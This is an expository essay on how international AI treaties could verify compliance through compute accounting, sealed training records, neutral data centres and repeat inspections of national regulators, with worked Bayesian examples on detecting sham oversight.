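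Most proposals for direct verification concentrate on compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier AI requires it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say outsiders must check both that declared computing follows the rules and that nobody is using thousands of chips for months without declaring it. They propose six layers of verification that work largely independently, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others. The table shows how each layer could help reveal what the regulator missed or ignored. The last column gives their assessment from July 2025.

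| Layer | What it could show about the regulator | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips that log their activity | Whether the runs it approved are the ones that took place | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps that read data passing between chips | Whether it missed an undeclared run at a site it inspects | Could fit existing chips, but needs development |
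| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs account for all of a site's computing | Could fit existing chips, but needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether it ignored a violation that staff reported | Nearly ready; depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether its files match what engineers remember | Nearly ready; depends on how well people lie |
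| National intelligence | Whether its register of data centres is complete | In use for other treaties; hard for third parties to check |

Treaty drafters could extend the interviews and whistleblower protection to the regulator's own inspectors. An inspector would know if a superior had softened a report, which a power meter could not detect. These layers also need the least new technology.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies much more heavily on direct checks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The coalition of states behind the agreement, led by the United States and China, would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Nobody could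 keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

That limit is fairly well matched to the thresholds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. But a cheating developer could link several small groups of chips, and better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2), a developer could achieve with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today. This is one reason they would also restrict research on algorithms.

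The draft only partly avoids the two-level problem. Someone has to find the chips before inspectors can monitor them, and Scher and colleagues assign this search to intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement. A police force that did not want to find a national champion's hidden data centre could search badly. Other states' intelligence agencies might find the site anyway, but might also miss it.

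### Checking a run without seeing the model

An inspector standing beside a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about what it is computing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Those tools should also let outsiders test a regulator's conclusions without obtaining valuable information. For example, if a developer reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under a treaty limit of 10²⁶, and the regulator confirms the figure, outsiders should be able to test that conclusion.

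Outsiders would first compare the serial numbers of the chips in the data centre with the chip makers' sales records and the regulator's register. A missing batch of chips would show that the regulator's information was incomplete. A full count would put an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done.

They would also need a record that the company could not rewrite. While training a model, a developer regularly saves copies of it, called checkpoints. Software can turn each checkpoint, and the code and data used to produce it, into a short digital fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint, but changing even one digit of the original would produce a different fingerprint. The company would send the fingerprints to the treaty body during training and keep the files.

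Later, inspectors would choose random stretches of training. The company would load the checkpoints, code and data for those stretches onto computers that both sides trusted. These computers would check that the files matched the fingerprints, rerun the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results. If the company had divided the run into 1,000 stretches and falsified 50 of them, a random sample of 50 would include at least one falsified stretch about 93% of the time.

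*Verification for International AI Governance* describes how the trusted computers could sit in a neutral data centre, in a country not closely allied with either side. Both sides would inspect the building and its equipment, and nothing could enter or leave without their agreement. Each might also be able to wipe the machines if the other tried to seize them. The centre would release only a yes or no to each question, such as whether the company had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even 1,000 such answers would be 125 bytes, far too little to carry a model's secrets. If automated checks could not settle a question, human assessors could examine the files and give a one-word answer. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years afterwards, though the paper describes that as unworkable in most situations.

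The centre would need to be fairly large. Repeating 50 of the 1,000 stretches would take 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 12 days on 10,000 chips. Inspectors could save time by checking fewer stretches, but they would be more likely to miss a false one.

A successful check would confirm the regulator's findings about the declared run. It would not rule out another run on the same chips, so inspectors would still need network taps or power meters. It also could not show whether the regulator would have acted if the company had exceeded the limit.

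### What is ready in late 2026

Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Several recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is processing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this already allows limited checks on computations that are not very sensitive, but checking the most sensitive ones would require serious investment in security. A more optimistic article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a method that Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit, have tested together. It argues that developers and government institutes could already use this method at scale.

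That pilot is good evidence that the method works between organisations that want it to work, but much weaker evidence that it would work with a government that owns the building, controls the power supply and can send engineers to attack the chips. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around both the chip-based features and the external devices until researchers made substantial progress.

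Training runs are also hard to repeat exactly. A comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a LessWrong post, points out that a single unpredictable component can change the result, and that a software update can do the same without anyone noticing. Engineers have made one model produce exactly repeatable answers, but doing this for every training run across a company's computers would be far harder. Inspectors could accept results that nearly match, but a cheat might then hide small changes within the permitted margin.

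Chinese researchers are also interested in these methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of some computations, but proving a whole frontier training run this way is currently far too expensive.

*Verification for International AI Governance* judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. It said states could start building the neutral data centre immediately, although some of the security problems had no publicly known solutions. At a meeting in May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers were still examining how to make such methods work under real conditions (*AViD Workshop 2026*,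 2026). That August, the American think tank IFP was still recommending that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Negotiators who wanted an agreement in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on people, documents, chip records and intelligence.

### Who would do the inspecting?

On 24 November 2026, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), on how the two countries could check each other. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, sealed training records under proof, and chip counts and network taps under infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussions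 with governments and industry.

These proposals also stress turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. "Our regulator is effective" is too vague to test. A government could instead claim that its regulator had examined every training run above 10²⁶ operations within 30 days, and its partners could compare the dates in the regulator's files with the sealed training records.

Shih and colleagues also consider how to develop verification technology that both countries would trust. Gaining that trust may be as difficult as the engineering, because neither government would want a device in its data centres that the other had designed alone.

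Past treaties give some indication of who would carry out the inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and international organisations provided the inspectors in 4.9%. Under treaties with more parties, international organisations provided them in 47.4% of cases. International organisations were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring as states that inspected each other.

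The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, backed by continuous monitoring of indicators such as power use and chip exports. Their data support this only moderately, since more than half of the cases under the larger treaties did not involve an international organisation. The data also don't show how well the arrangements negotiators chose worked in practice. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the precedents clearly support mutual inspection.

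Mutual inspection has even extended to private companies. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, an American company. But they were looking for large missiles, so they did not need to read the company's files.

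The database has no category for inspectors who check a domestic regulator's work, so it offers little guidance on whether direct or indirect verification would suit AI better.

### Reopening the regulator's cases

One way to combine the two would be to have outsiders repeat some of the regulator's investigations. Trager and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in forestry, where more than 40 organisations certify wood to Forest Stewardship Council standards and a separate body audits those organisations.

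For AI, the regulator could send the treaty body a digital fingerprint of its full report whenever it closed a case. This would prevent it from rewriting its conclusions after learning which cases the treaty body had chosen to check. The treaty body would select every case about the largest training runs and a random sample of the others, including cases that the regulator had closed without action. Its inspectors would investigate each selected case before reading the regulator's report. They could submit questions about secret files to a neutral data centre, which would return only yes-or-no answers.

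Disagreements between the inspectors and the regulator would help identify what had gone wrong. If the inspectors found a violation that the regulator had missed, the regulator probably lacked information or skill. If the regulator had found the violation but dropped the case, the state's treaty partners would have reason to suspect regulatory capture or a government order. If the regulator had found something that the inspectors missed, the treaty body would learn that its staff needed to improve.

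Repeating a few inspections could reveal a poor regulator. If the regulator reached the wrong conclusion in 20% of its cases, ten repeat inspections would uncover at least one error 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), provided the inspectors made no mistakes. But inspectors could recheck only cases the regulator had opened. They would still need chip records, informants or intelligence to find runs the regulator didn't know about.

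### Weighing the evidence in a country with five developers

Treaty partners would have to combine all this into a judgement. In an invented example, a country has five frontier developers, and its partners think its oversight is equally likely to be effective or a sham. They then learn that the country has a licensing statute, that its regulator has imposed a costly penalty on the largest developer, and that a repeat inspection has matched the regulator's findings.

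What matters is how much likelier each fact is if oversight is effective than if it is a sham:

new odds = old odds × (chance under effective oversight ÷ chance under a sham)

The chances in the table are assumptions. The last column shows the result after the partners combine each piece of evidence with those above it.

| Evidence | Chance if effective | Chance if a sham | Ratio | Probability that oversight is effective |
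|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing statute | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Costly penalty | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 81% |
| Matching repeat inspection | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 93% |

The statute barely raises the probability, because nearly every government would pass one whether or not it meant to enforce it. The lack of a statute would by itself lower the probability from 50% to 17%. If the statute and the penalty were in place, a repeat inspection that contradicted the regulator would lower it from 81% to 37%.

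The conclusion also depends on how likely each partner thought effective oversight was before seeing the evidence. A rival that initially gave it a 10% chance would reach 58% after seeing all three pieces of favourable evidence, so two governments could reasonably disagree about whether to trust the same file.

The calculation multiplies the ratios, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A government running a sham could stage them together. It might agree a penalty with the developer in advance, prepare a perfect case file to go with it, and steer the inspectors towards that file. A match would then be equally likely (0.9) under a sham and under effective oversight, so it would provide no evidence either way, and the probability would fall back to 81%.

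Staging could also make the penalty less convincing. The figure of 0.15 assumes that few sham regulators would impose one. Once governments knew their partners were looking for a costly penalty, more of them might arrange one. If half of sham regulators imposed one, the probability would fall to 56%, only slightly higher than with the statute alone.

The inspectors could restore much of the check's value as evidence by choosing the developer themselves. If the government had prepared only one of the five files, a random choice would pick it one time in five. The chance of a match if the oversight were a sham would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The next table gives the probability of effective oversight, based on all three pieces of evidence, for each combination of assumptions.

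| Case the inspectors repeat | 15% of shams impose a costly penalty | 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| One that nobody prepared | 93% | 79% |
| One of five at random, with one prepared | 90% | 73% |
| The one the government prepared | 81% | 56% |

Repeating cases at two randomly chosen developers and finding a match both times would raise the 73% to 86%. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because the same officials would have handled both cases and a government expecting two inspections might prepare more than one file.
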